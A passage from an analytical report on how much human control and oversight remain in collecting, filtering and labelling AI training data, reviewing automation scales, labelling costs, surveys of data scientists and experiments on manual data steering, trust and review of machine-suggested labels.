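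Some people also dislike the role. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but its constant questions annoyed people. Some reported that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. These are self-reports from people who were not paid annotators, and nobody measured their attention. But the reports fit Endsley and Kiris's idea that automation turns people into passive processors of information.

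People can also write labelling rules and let software apply them to every record. In an example from Li and colleagues, the task is to decide whether a sentence is for or against a politician named Smith. One rule maps phrases such as "agree with" and "trust" to "favour". A longer rule, which takes priority, maps a negation followed by such a phrase to "against". The sentence "I do not agree with Smith being president" therefore gets the label "against".

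A rule affects every record it matches. The hospital reviewer who corrected 40 of the clinic's 1,000 letters could perhaps have written one rule that relabelled all of them. But a mistake in a rule also affects every match. For example, a rule that marks letters containing "chest pain" as urgent will also mark every letter that mentions "no chest pain".

When several rules apply to the same record, they may disagree. Li and colleagues measure this with the vote entropy,

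−Σ (Vᵢ/C) · log(Vᵢ/C)

where C is the number of rules and Vᵢ the number that vote for label i. With four rules, an even split between two labels gives 0.69 and a unanimous vote gives 0. People can then review the tenth of the records with the most disagreement, along with any that no rule covers. This has the same blind spot as the margin, since four rules that make the same mistake agree perfectly.

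Li and colleagues combined rules, active learning and suggestions from a language model in one system, and compared it with other methods in a study of 36 people with a background in computing. One task was to label 10,000 short posts as positive or negative. People using the combined system reached 85 per cent accuracy much sooner than people who labelled by hand or only wrote rules, though at that accuracy 1,500 labels are wrong. The study also included a fully automatic method, but it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, so that comparison is weak evidence of what current models can do.

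Automatic cleaning divides the work in a similar way to filtering. Software looks for duplicates, missing values and impossible entries, such as a patient aged 212, and proposes a correction. If it waits for approval, it is working at level 5. However, people usually approve corrections in batches. Someone who agrees to "remove 2,300 duplicates" may have looked at five of them, and would not know that some were letters about different patients written from the same template.

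Language models can now label data. A person writes instructions that define the labels, the model labels every record, and the person audits a sample. If the sample contains too many errors, she usually changes the instructions instead of correcting labels one at a time. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a language model, describes using another model to find particular types of clause in contracts. For the types that the other model identified poorly, the developers wrote longer instructions based on the labelling handbook.

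Preference judgements are at level 3 when a person makes them, because the computer has already narrowed the options to two answers. If both answers contain the same mistake, choosing between them won't remove it. A model can also make the choice, which moves the judgement up to about level 8.

With synthetic data, a model writes the record as well as the label. For one dataset, NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a language model turn each into a question. Adding these questions near the end of a smaller model's training raised its score on a test of factual knowledge from 40 to 50 per cent. Nobody has to read a synthetic record before a model trains on it, and there are too many records for almost anyone to read them all.

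### The methods on the scale

The placements in this table are original to this report, and some are debatable. They assume a typical setup for each method, and a small change in the default can move a method by a level or two.

| Step | Method | Level | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting | Choosing files by hand | 1 | Selects every record |
| Collecting | Web crawler | 8 | Sets the rules and can inspect the results |
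| Collecting | Synthetic data | 8 | Writes the instructions and can read samples |
| Filtering | Automatic cleaning with approval | 5 | Approves each batch of corrections |
| Filtering | Rules or a classifier applied to web pages | 8 | Sets the criteria and can inspect what they removed |
| Labelling | Labelling by hand | 1 | Chooses every label |
| Labelling | Preference judgements by people | 3 | Picks one of two answers |
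| Labelling | Pre-annotation | 5 | Accepts or corrects every suggestion |
| Labelling | Active learning | 7 for choosing cases, 1 for labels | Labels the cases that the software selects |
| Labelling | Human rules applied by software | 1 for writing rules, 8 for applying them | Writes the rules and can inspect the labels |
| Labelling | Language model with sample audits | 8 | Writes the instructions and checks a sample |
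| Mixing | Small trial models suggest the proportions | 4 | Adopts the suggestion or doesn't |
| Checking | Software that raises an alarm past a threshold | 9 | Looks when an alarm comes |
| Releasing | Sign-off on a finished dataset | 5 | Approves the start of training |
| Releasing | Scheduled retraining on new data | 6 | Can stop it before it starts |

Two methods each have two numbers because they split a task between the person and the software in the way that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. Averaging the numbers would be misleading. Placing active learning at "level 4", for example, would suggest that the person weighs a recommendation, but she has complete control over the label and almost none over the selection.

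The scale also works slightly differently for data than for the phone. At level 7, the phone has already deleted the photos, whereas labels assigned by software have no effect until training begins. Until then, people can still change the labels if they kept the original records. Afterwards, a correction requires more training. In principle, people therefore have ample opportunity to intervene in a dataset labelled at level 8, provided that somebody asks to see the labels before training begins.

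Level 10 is missing from the table because few developers would choose it, but they can still end up there by reusing other people's data. For example, if a hospital downloads a public set of medical letters and the original team kept no record of what it filtered out, nobody at the hospital can review or reverse those decisions.

### What 100,000 records cost

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 unlabelled letters and one nurse to label them. She takes 30 seconds to read a letter and choose a label, and three seconds to approve a suggested label.

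| Arrangement | Time | What she has seen | What she could still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels every letter | 833 hours | Every letter | Any label, and the categories themselves |
| Approves every suggestion | 83 hours | Every suggested label and a glimpse of each letter | Any label whose error she notices |
| Labels 10,000 letters picked by active learning | 83 hours | A tenth of the letters, mostly hard ones | Those labels directly, the others through the model |
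| Audits 1,000 random letters | 8 hours | One letter in a hundred | Those labels, or the instructions for the whole set |

At 40 hours a week, she needs about five months to label everything, two weeks to approve the suggestions and one day for the audit. Only the first arrangement involves reading all the letters. Most people read about four words a second, so in three seconds she can read about a dozen words, probably the greeting and the start of a sentence.

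The 83 hours for approval also assume that she never corrects anything, so an employer who budgets only 83 hours leaves her no time for corrections. If 5 per cent of the suggestions are wrong and she spends 30 seconds on each of those 5,000 letters, she needs about 37 more hours.

Active learning takes the same 83 hours, but she spends them reading 10,000 letters properly. This is probably a better use of her time if the model is uncertain about the letters it gets wrong, and a worse one if it is confident about them.

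The audit gives her a good estimate of the overall error rate. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, she would expect to find about 50 errors in her 1,000 letters, and could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate lies between roughly 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. But correcting those 50 errors leaves about 4,950 in place. To fix the rest, she has to work out what the errors have in common, change the instructions and run the labelling again.

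An audit is much worse at finding small clusters of errors. If the software has mislabelled the 100 letters about one rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 contains one of them on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Even if she finds no errors, she can only conclude, at the same level of confidence, that fewer than about 300 of the 100,000 labels are wrong, and those errors could all concern the same disease.

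### What data scientists wanted in 2020

In May 2020, IBM researchers surveyed employees of a multinational IT company about automation in their work. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 217 people who had worked on data science projects, mostly in technical roles. The researchers recruited them through the company's chat channels and personal contacts, and only 75 completed the whole survey.

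The survey used five levels. At L0 the person does everything, and at L1 she chooses a method that the software then runs. At L2 the system suggests what to do and the person approves or changes it, which corresponds to levels 4 and 5 on the ten-level scale. At L3 the system acts and keeps the person informed, and she can intervene at any time, which resembles levels 6 and 7. At L4 the system acts without any human involvement.

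Most respondents said that they currently worked at L0. Averaged over ten stages of a project, 42 per cent wanted L2 in future, 22 per cent wanted L3 and 14 per cent wanted full automation. Their preferences depended on the stage:

- People wanted the least automation in working out what a project requires and in using its results to make decisions. Some still preferred none at all for the requirements and for verifying the finished model.
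- They wanted the most in deploying models, building them, and creating the variables that a model receives. Deployment attracted the most support for full automation, but even there it was not the most popular choice.
- For obtaining and cleaning data, some of the engineers who run models in production wanted full automation. They preferred to keep people involved in most other stages.

Choosing variables is one of the main ways people can control what a model learns, so the wish to automate it matters here. Wang and colleagues warn that software without knowledge of the subject can create meaningless variables, such as the absolute value of gender, that still seem to improve the model. Respondents may have sensed this risk, because they also asked for the most explanation at this stage and in deployment.

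Preferences also differed between professions. Data scientists mostly wanted L2 or L3. Subject experts and people in supporting roles tended to want L3 or L4, except when setting the requirements. A doctor on such a project might be willing to leave data cleaning to software, even though she is the person most likely to notice if it deletes the wrong letters.

Wang and colleagues concluded that automated systems should always keep people involved. The survey shows that many practitioners wanted this, but it does not show that human involvement would catch errors. For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 data workers and managers and found a conflict between speed and oversight. Many interviewees valued charts for following what the automation was doing, but found that good ones took so long to make that they slowed the work, often for little benefit.

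*Data Agents* (2026) proposes a newer scale for software that manages, prepares and analyses data, inspired by the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from L0, where people do all the work, to L5. From L4, the software needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions. The scale is useful for comparing products, but judging control over a dataset would still require a separate rating for every step. The ten-level scale has the advantage of distinguishing approval at level 5 from a veto at level 6.

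### What developers do now

The 2020 survey is now out of date, at least for large language models. Wang and colleagues expected fully automated data science to remain out of reach for years, if not decades. Developers today let software make nearly all the decisions about individual records, while people decide on the criteria, examples and instructions.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the process in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Fixed rules removed spam, adult sites, non-English text and pages of unsuitable length, among other things, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut this to 9.7 billion. Spending three seconds on each of the original documents would take one person about 105,000 working years.

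Software then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and scored their quality. To score quality, the developers trained a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, to distinguish a chosen set of texts from ordinary web pages. The set included simple explanations and conversations with chatbots. Whoever chose those texts influenced billions of decisions without seeing the documents being scored.

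Removing personal information from academic PDFs combined several levels. A conference paper and a bank statement can both contain a name and an employer, but only the bank statement is private. Human annotators helped work out which types of document are unsuitable for the public and which personal details matter. This part was close to level 1. Two language models then classified the documents and rules determined which to remove, at about level 8. This eliminated 4.9 per cent of the documents, nearly eight million. One model received only the first page of each document and the other only the first 5,000 characters, so they could miss private details further in.

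The developers chose the mixture by training many small models on different proportions of the data, about five models per category. They used the results to predict how well any mixture would perform and searched for the best one. People still chose the tests that defined "best" and limited how often a document could repeat. In one round they also fixed the mixture at 75 per cent web text and 25 per cent computer code, while the software optimised the mix of programming languages. Code made up 6.9 per cent of the text in the final mixture, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the available data.

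Models play an even larger part in the later stages of training. To produce example conversations for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had one model write several answers to each question and another pick the best. The first model then replied as the user. People supplied the strategies for those replies, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption.

NVIDIA also describes a human check on automated filtering. The developers machine-translated 45,000 safety examples into six languages, translated them back into English and compared the results with the originals. They discarded examples with a similarity score below 0.8, which removed 10 to 15 per cent in each language. People then spot-checked the translations with the highest and lowest scores. This can confirm that the lowest-scoring translations were bad and the highest-scoring ones were good, but the filter is most likely to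 be wrong about translations that score close to 0.8.

Anthropic publishes less detail. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. The summary does not give the synthetic share, and it describes the removal of illegal content only as filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking, so an outsider cannot place these steps on the scale. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 adds that paid workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, so people evidently still make some of the preference judgements.

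*It's All Training* (2026), which presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic text, is at the far end of the ten levels. Its developers used a classifier to rate the quality of this text, then ran a second one in case the first favoured an encyclopaedic style. The second classifier rated educational value from 0 to 5, giving the synthetic text an average of 2.23 and text from Wikipedia 1.64. It rated only 100 documents from each source, few enough for a person to read in a day or two.

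Automated ratings can be badly wrong. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of web documents from 0 to 5. Its audit of 975 documents in the most severe category found that only 2.7 per cent belonged there and 61 per cent were harmless, including safety data sheets and source code. A developer who deleted the whole category would mostly lose harmless text. Some documents also appeared two to seven times in the training data, and every copy received the same score, so any mistake was repeated. Among 1,000 documents in the next two categories, the audit found only three that the classifier should have put in the most severe one. But all the audited documents had already been flagged, so the audit does not show how much harmful text the classifier passed as safe.

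## Does manual control of training data improve the model and keep people watchful?

Developers now leave most decisions about individual records to software. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) ran the most direct test so far of returning some of those decisions to people. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, healthcare workers adjusted the training data of a diabetes model, either by hand or by approving automatic corrections. Those who worked by hand got higher accuracy scores, but it is less certain that their models were better, and the researchers did not measure whether the workers were more watchful.

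### Ten minutes with a diabetes model

The 74 participants included doctors, nurses and paramedics, some of them still in training. All had cared for diabetic patients. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online panel, and assigned 37 at random to each group.

The model predicted whether a woman had type 2 diabetes from eight variables, including her blood glucose, blood pressure, age and body mass index (BMI). It learned from a widely used dataset of 768 records of Pima women, a Native American people. Many measurements are missing, and the dataset records them as zero. Some women have a blood pressure of zero in the data, and nearly half have an insulin level of zero. The researchers chose the dataset because of these faults, to see whether healthcare workers could find and correct them.

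Both groups had a dashboard showing the model's accuracy, its main decision rules, the variables that influenced it most, the spread of values in the data and a score for data quality. The groups used different screens to change the data. On the manual screen, participants chose which variables the model received and set an upper and a lower limit for each. For example, they could drop blood pressure or exclude all patients over 80. The automated screen listed problems that software had found, such as extreme values. For each problem, it showed an estimate of the harm, a chart of the data before and after correction, and a short explanation. Participants selected the problems they wanted to fix, and the software corrected them.

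On the ten-level scale, the manual screen was at about level 1 for deciding which data to use, and the automated screen was at level 5 because the software corrected only what people approved. "Manual" here means that participants set rules, which the software then applied to every patient. Neither screen let participants review patients one at a time or change a label.

Participants had ten minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far as they could. They could retrain it as often as they liked and saw the new score each time. The table gives the results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two screens worked equally well.

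| Measure | Result | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | Higher in the manual group | < 0.001 |
| Share of attempts that raised accuracy | 0.71 manual, 0.51 automated | 0.005 |
| Mouse clicks | More in the manual group | < 0.001 |
| Time spent pointing at the screen's controls and charts | No significant difference | 0.41 |
| Number of times people retrained the model | No significant difference | 0.30 |
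| Change in trust | No significant difference | 0.90 |
| Change in how well people felt they understood the system | No significant difference | 0.09 |
| Change in objective understanding | No significant difference | 0.68 |

The difference in final accuracy was fairly large. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen participant in the manual condition would achieve higher accuracy than one in the automated condition about 77 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. It does not measure the difference in percentage points.

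Bhattacharya and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the manual group raised the accuracy above its starting value, against 67 per cent of the automated group. With 37 people in each group, that is about 31 against 25, and a difference of six people is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from 3 points in favour of automation to 35 points in favour of manual control. An experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 17-point gap. The case for the manual screen therefore depends more on how far people raised the score and how often an attempt succeeded than on how many people raised it at all.

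Objective understanding, the closest measure in this experiment to situation awareness, tested whether participants could identify what drove the model's predictions and work out how a change would affect them. Scores rose significantly in the manual group (p = 0.019) but not in the automated group (p = 0.093). The direct comparison between the groups found no notable difference, and nearly equal gains can fall on either side of the significance threshold. These scores therefore don't establish that hands-on work taught people more, which is what Endsley and Kiris's idea about active and passive processing would suggest.

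### Did the models improve, or only the scores?

A higher score means a better model only if the test stays the same. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not specify which patients they used to calculate accuracy, or whether the limits participants set also removed patients from the test. This omission matters a great deal for the manual group, because setting limits was half of what it could do.

Suppose the test contains 150 patients and the model is right about 120 of them, or 80 per cent. Thirty of the 150 have glucose levels in a middle range where diabetes is hard to predict, and the model is right about only 15 of those. If a participant's limit excludes these 30 patients from the test as well as the training data, the score rises to 105 out of 120, or 87.5 per cent, even if the model's answers for the remaining patients stay the same. A clinic that used the model would still see patients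 in the middle range. This problem would not arise if the limits applied only to the training data. The paper leaves open whether they also applied to the test data, and the answer could change what the main result means.

The automated group may also have had a tool unsuited to the task. In the research group's earlier work, the automatic corrections aim to improve data quality, for instance by reducing extreme values or balancing the numbers of diabetic and healthy patients. Participants, however, had to maximise accuracy, and the two aims can conflict. Imagine 100 patients, 35 of them diabetic. A model that finds 20 of the diabetics and wrongly flags 6 healthy people is right about 79 patients. After balancing, it might find 27 diabetics and wrongly flag 16 healthy people. It would then be right about only 76 patients, but it would miss 8 diabetics instead of 15, and many doctors would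 prefer it. Bhattacharya and colleagues recognise the conflict and leave open whether healthcare workers should put accuracy or data quality first.

The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that healthcare workers who could choose variables and set limits achieved a higher displayed score in ten minutes than those who could only choose among ready-made corrections. The result is still useful because these workers had no training in machine learning, and having more control did not lead them to ruin the model.

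### Keeping the best of several tries

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by the same group, shows how the scoring worked in a very similar system. Seventy healthcare workers received the same records and had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from 80 per cent. Every participant had both the manual and the automated screen. The researchers randomised only whether the dashboard explained the data, the model or both.

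| Dashboard explained | Success rate by hand | Success rate with automatic corrections | Seconds per success by hand | Seconds per success with automatic corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The data | 0.64 | 0.43 | 17.7 | 61.6 |
| The model | 0.46 | 0.34 | 42.2 | 62.3 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.59 | 15.3 | 33.1 |

Manual changes succeeded more often in all three groups and took less time per success. However, participants chose when to use each screen, so they may have worked by hand when they had a good idea and tried the automatic corrections when they had run out of ideas. The later experiment removed this problem by assigning people to a screen. Manual changes still succeeded more often, but the time saving was no longer statistically significant.

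People who saw both kinds of explanation did best, with 16 of 18 raising the accuracy. It is less clear which kind helped more on its own. The paper reports that 59.25 per cent of those who saw explanations of the data succeeded, against 40 per cent of those who saw explanations of the model. But these groups had 25 and 27 members respectively, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people. Each percentage fits the other group's size, so the figures may have been swapped. The success rates in the table still favour explanations of the data.

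The accuracy shown on screen in this experiment was measured on the test set, and the researchers told participants to return to their best configuration before finishing. Both choices are natural, but together they make the final score too optimistic, because people who check the score after every change and keep the best result are using the test patients' data to develop the model.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. Suppose the test set holds 154 patients, a fifth of the total, and retraining changes the model's answer for 15 of them. If the change in the data makes no real difference, each new answer is as likely to be right as wrong, so the score rises half the time. Someone who makes three such independent changes has an 88 per cent chance of beating the starting score at least once. In the 74-person experiment, 84 and 67 per cent of participants beat the starting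 score. If that experiment scored people in the same way, these percentages alone do not show that anybody's model improved.

Luck of this kind affects both groups, so it cannot explain the whole difference between them, but it may have helped the manual group more. That group could choose which of the eight variables to keep in 255 ways, even before setting any limits, whereas the automated screen offered only a short list of corrections. Larger changes also alter more answers, which makes scores vary more by chance. If 30 answers change instead of 15, the typical swing grows from about four patients to between five and six, and the best result a person can get by luck improves too.

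To measure the effect, researchers need examples that participants never see. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied 25 students and researchers who knew some machine learning. Each received a model that had learned from 400 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. Participants saw the model's score on another 100 reviews, the development set, while a test set of 2,500 reviews stayed hidden.

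The model used about 6,460 words and short phrases as variables. Participants saw 56 of the most informative words one at a time, each with ten snippets from reviews and the score the model would get with and without the word. They marked it as relevant or irrelevant. If they marked it irrelevant, the model lost the word and trained again. Wu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score,

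F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the reviews called positive that really are positive, and R is the share of positive reviews that the model finds.

Participants could see the development set and their scores on it. The average F1 on that set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on the hidden test set it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so it is not evidence that participants made their models worse, but the models did not improve on the test set either. This is overfitting, in which a model fits particular examples better without improving on new ones.

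Participants used their own judgment rather than simply following the machine's score. On average, they removed about 28 of the 56 words. According to the score, they should have removed about 26, but only 14 words were on both lists, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Whether a word sounded positive or negative influenced their decisions about three times as much as the score did. In the survey afterwards, they rated the score as neither very important nor very accurate. Although they had complete authority over each word, their models did not improve.

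Wu and colleagues suspect the problem is that people make one small decision at a time. The word "awful" is obviously informative about a film, but the model may already get the same information from a dozen other words, which a person looking at one word cannot see. To test how general the problem was, they simulated users who followed rules based on the participants' behaviour, in 97,200 runs with different datasets, types of model and ways of choosing words. On average, the edits made no difference. They helped somewhat when the simulated user had only 500 examples and did harm with 5,000, probably because a person's general knowledge adds less when the model has plenty of data.

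The diabetes dataset has 768 records, much closer to the size at which editing helped. It also has eight variables instead of thousands, and a nurse knows a good deal about each. So it is quite possible that the healthcare workers improved their models. But in a small dataset, a few patients can shift the score by chance, which makes a hidden test set more necessary. Careless limits are also riskier. A participant who sensibly decides that nobody has an insulin level of zero, and raises the lower limit, removes nearly half of the patients. The EXMOS paper warns that large cuts can cause overfitting and recommends that the software alert people to them.

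The diabetes experiments also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports 174 healthcare workers across three studies, which matches the two groups of 74 and 70 plus 30 interviewees. They all used the same 768 patients' records, so any peculiarity in those records could affect every result.

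### Experts who correct invented patients

Expert knowledge should matter most when people can correct what a record contains. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, let 35 healthcare workers do this with synthetic patients. The problem they wanted to solve was representation bias, where a model performs poorly for a group because the training data has too few examples of it. They measured it partly by the representation rate,

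r(a) = n(a) / n(largest group)

where n is the number of records in a group. If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild form of a disease and 150 with a moderate form, the moderate group has a rate of 0.3.

The participants worked with a different set of 4,303 patients. They looked for groups with too few records and chose how many new patient records a program should generate. The program imitates patterns in the existing data without using medical knowledge, so it can produce a patient with a high obesity level and an underweight BMI of less than 18. Participants could correct such records one by one or delete them, and then retrain the model.

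Twenty-four of the 35 participants raised the accuracy from its starting value of 93 per cent, by 2.1 per cent on average, and the other 11 left it unchanged. Thirty-one made the groups more evenly represented. Participants were told not to sacrifice accuracy, and their freedom to discard bad changes and try again may explain much of why nobody lowered it.

The researchers compared participants with a program, not with a second group of people. The program searched for the settings that gave the most even representation, without any expert input, and reached 93.8 per cent. They report that participants beat it by 1.3 per cent on average, but that figure fits the other numbers only if it leaves out the 11 people who made no progress. Over all 35 participants, the lead is about 0.6 per cent. The program was also not designed to maximise accuracy, and it could not repair individual records.

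The participants' choice of edits is better evidence that medical knowledge, and not just the amount of editing, improves the data. Those who raised the accuracy made about as many edits as those who did not, but more of their edits were to diagnostic measurements such as glucose, where the program apparently made more mistakes. Doctors also did better than nurses and other staff at evening out the groups, which fits the same explanation.

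But experts can also make data too tidy. The score for data quality fell after their edits, mainly because the variables had become more strongly correlated. Bhattacharya and colleagues think the experts may have restored real connections that the original data lacked. One participant, for example, changed the records of patients with a very low BMI and very high blood pressure because thin people generally have low blood pressure. But some thin people have high blood pressure, and a model trained without any such patients may predict poorly for them. Someone would have to compare the edited records with real patients to tell whether an edit corrected an error or imposed a stereotype. The paper's guidelines call for a final evaluation on separate, unedited data, which would be a good start.

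The experiment also showed, though it was not designed to, that people can control more data than they can review. The software set no limit on the number of synthetic patients, and some participants created more than 50,000. They had full authority over every record but only half an hour for the entire task. Reading 50,000 records at one second each would have taken nearly 14 hours. Some participants reported difficulty finding the faulty records. Someone with this many records controls the settings manually but, for most of the records, is in the same position as the auditor of an automated dataset.

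### Does being in control lower one's guard?

The researchers did not seed the data with known errors in any of these experiments. The diabetes data had natural faults, but the published results do not include how many people noticed the zeros. The manual group clicked more, mostly because setting a dozen limits takes more clicks than selecting a correction. Time spent pointing at things on the screen is a better but still crude sign of attention, and it did not differ between the groups.

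Ten minutes is also too short for the kind of complacency that pilots and plant operators develop. In the 1993 flight simulation, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks. The healthcare workers had a single task, a visible score and strong reasons to keep working. They had no long experience of software that was nearly always right. Their situation was very different from that of an employee who approves the same corrections every Monday for a year.

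Manual control may therefore prevent complacency, but it may also create a different kind. People may check a dataset they shaped themselves less carefully than one from a stranger. Psychologists have found several effects that suggest this.

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. She let some choose their ticket and gave the others one. When she later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. She called this the illusion of control, an expectation of success higher than the odds justify. If the illusion extends to training data, a reviewer might overestimate how much her corrections will help simply because she made them.

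Later work suggests that the lottery result is less general than it looked. In 2021 Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Being able to choose rarely made people more optimistic unless it actually improved their chances. When choice seemed to raise optimism without improving the odds, it was because some people already believed the options differed. Unlike a lottery player, a reviewer has some real influence, in her case over the model, and the danger is that she misjudges how much.

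People can most easily misjudge how much control they have when they cannot see the effect of what they do. In 2018 Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings meant to change which posts appeared. The settings worked for some users and did nothing useful for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not these worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed did not behave as expected. Settings that don't work are called placebo controls. Correcting a label could easily become one too, as with the hospital reviewer who corrected 40 letters while 960 others still had the wrong label.

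A little control can also make people more willing to rely on a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test results and let them choose between their own judgement and an imperfect statistical model. In one of their experiments, published in 2018, only about a third chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did if they could adjust each forecast slightly. In another experiment, people cared little whether they could move a forecast by ten percentile points or only two.

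The model forecast better than the participants, so relying on it was sensible, not complacent. But people accepted it for a reason that had little to do with its quality. A hospital that lets its staff adjust training data may similarly win their acceptance of the resulting model, even if the adjustments are too small to matter and nobody has looked at the rest of the data.

### Less trust, but more checking?

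Correcting a machine can also have the opposite effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes marking what a face detector had supposedly found. Some participants could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from this between rounds. A 45-second pause made the story believable. The others only marked each result as correct or incorrect, with no suggestion that the system would use their answers.

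In reality there was no detector. The researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance, with errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. They varied only the timing of the errors, so the boxes' accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback lowered trust in all three cases. They had expected people who gave feedback to trust a system more if it improved and less if it did not. People who corrected the boxes also thought the system was less accurate than did people who saw the same errors without correcting them. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in the scores. The researchers suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes it memorable, while a correct result passes quickly.

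Like Vaccaro's broken settings, the feedback was a placebo control, but it made people more critical rather than more content. One likely reason is that the face detector's errors were obvious and participants had to deal with every one, whereas people who adjust a feed don't know which posts they are missing. Work on training data can resemble either case. People who correct labels one at a time keep seeing mistakes, while people who set limits for 768 patients, or weights for a hundred thousand letters, see a new score and few mistakes. If this explanation is right, working directly on records should make people more sceptical than working on settings, but nobody has compared the two.

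Trust did not change significantly in either group of the 74-person experiment. In *Explanatory Debiasing* it rose by about 7 per cent after the task, but there was no comparison group to show whether control was the reason, and participants had also watched tutorial videos, seen explanations and, in most cases, seen the accuracy go up. Some people found control unnerving. One participant in the manual group of the 74-person experiment worried about changing medical data directly because "incorrect changes can be too risky". In the EXMOS interviews, six of the ten people who saw only explanations of the model feared that their mistakes would lead to poor predictions.

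Even consistent findings about trust would not show whether people check. Trust is an opinion, which researchers measure by asking whether people agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably". Whether people check also depends on time, effort and the consequences of a mistake. A nurse may distrust the software but approve its suggestions because 300 more are waiting, or trust it but still open one record in 20 because her job requires it. In the face detector experiment, the groups differed in trust, but nearly everybody checked. Everyone had to judge every photograph, and the researchers removed only four of the 157 recruits for getting too many wrong. The experiment does not show what participants would have done if checking had been optional.

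Checking and model accuracy also don't always go together. A person can improve a model's score without examining anything, by trying settings until one works. Wu's participants examined each word, but their models did not improve on new reviews.

A better experiment could keep most of the design with 74 healthcare workers and add one fault to the data. Suppose the records from one clinic give glucose in a different unit, so that a normal value appears as 5.5 instead of 99. Some participants would work by hand and others would approve corrections, over several weeks instead of ten minutes. The researchers could record who opened the chart of glucose values, who reported the problem and who fixed it, and then test each model on patients from that clinic whose records nobody had seen. They would need to record each of these separately, because a participant might notice a few strangely low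 values, raise the lower limit for glucose to 40 and so delete every patient from the clinic. This would have counted as a success in the original experiment if her model's accuracy went up.

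## Do people who review machine-suggested labels catch the errors?

The diabetes experiments measured how far people could raise a score rather than how many known errors they caught. Two large experiments on pre-annotation from 2025 come closer to measuring the latter. When the suggestions were clearly right or wrong, people caught most simple slips but missed most errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules. When the labels were a matter of interpretation, people moved strongly towards the machine's suggestions.

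### Ten emission values

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one at a time, with a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 emissions are those from a company's supply chain, excluding the electricity it buys. Participants compared the suggestion with the table and marked it as correct or incorrect.

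The researchers wrote the suggestions without using an AI, and planted every error, copying the kinds a language model had made on similar tables. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups by varying three things. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three right ones. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. Because the first three tables differed between groups, the researchers scored only the last seven, of which four had a wrong suggestion and three a right one.

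People who had to type in a value rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the researchers had predicted, but also more of the right ones. They were 68 per cent accurate, against 66 per cent for the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, speed and attitudes to AI. Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best, but the bonus was also a weak incentive, because it was small and nine in ten people wouldn't get it.

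The abstract states the first result more strongly than the results section, which mentions only a weak tendency to save work. The abstract says that requiring a correction "reduced human engagement", but the experiment found that people made fewer rejections, and some of the rejections they avoided would have been mistakes.

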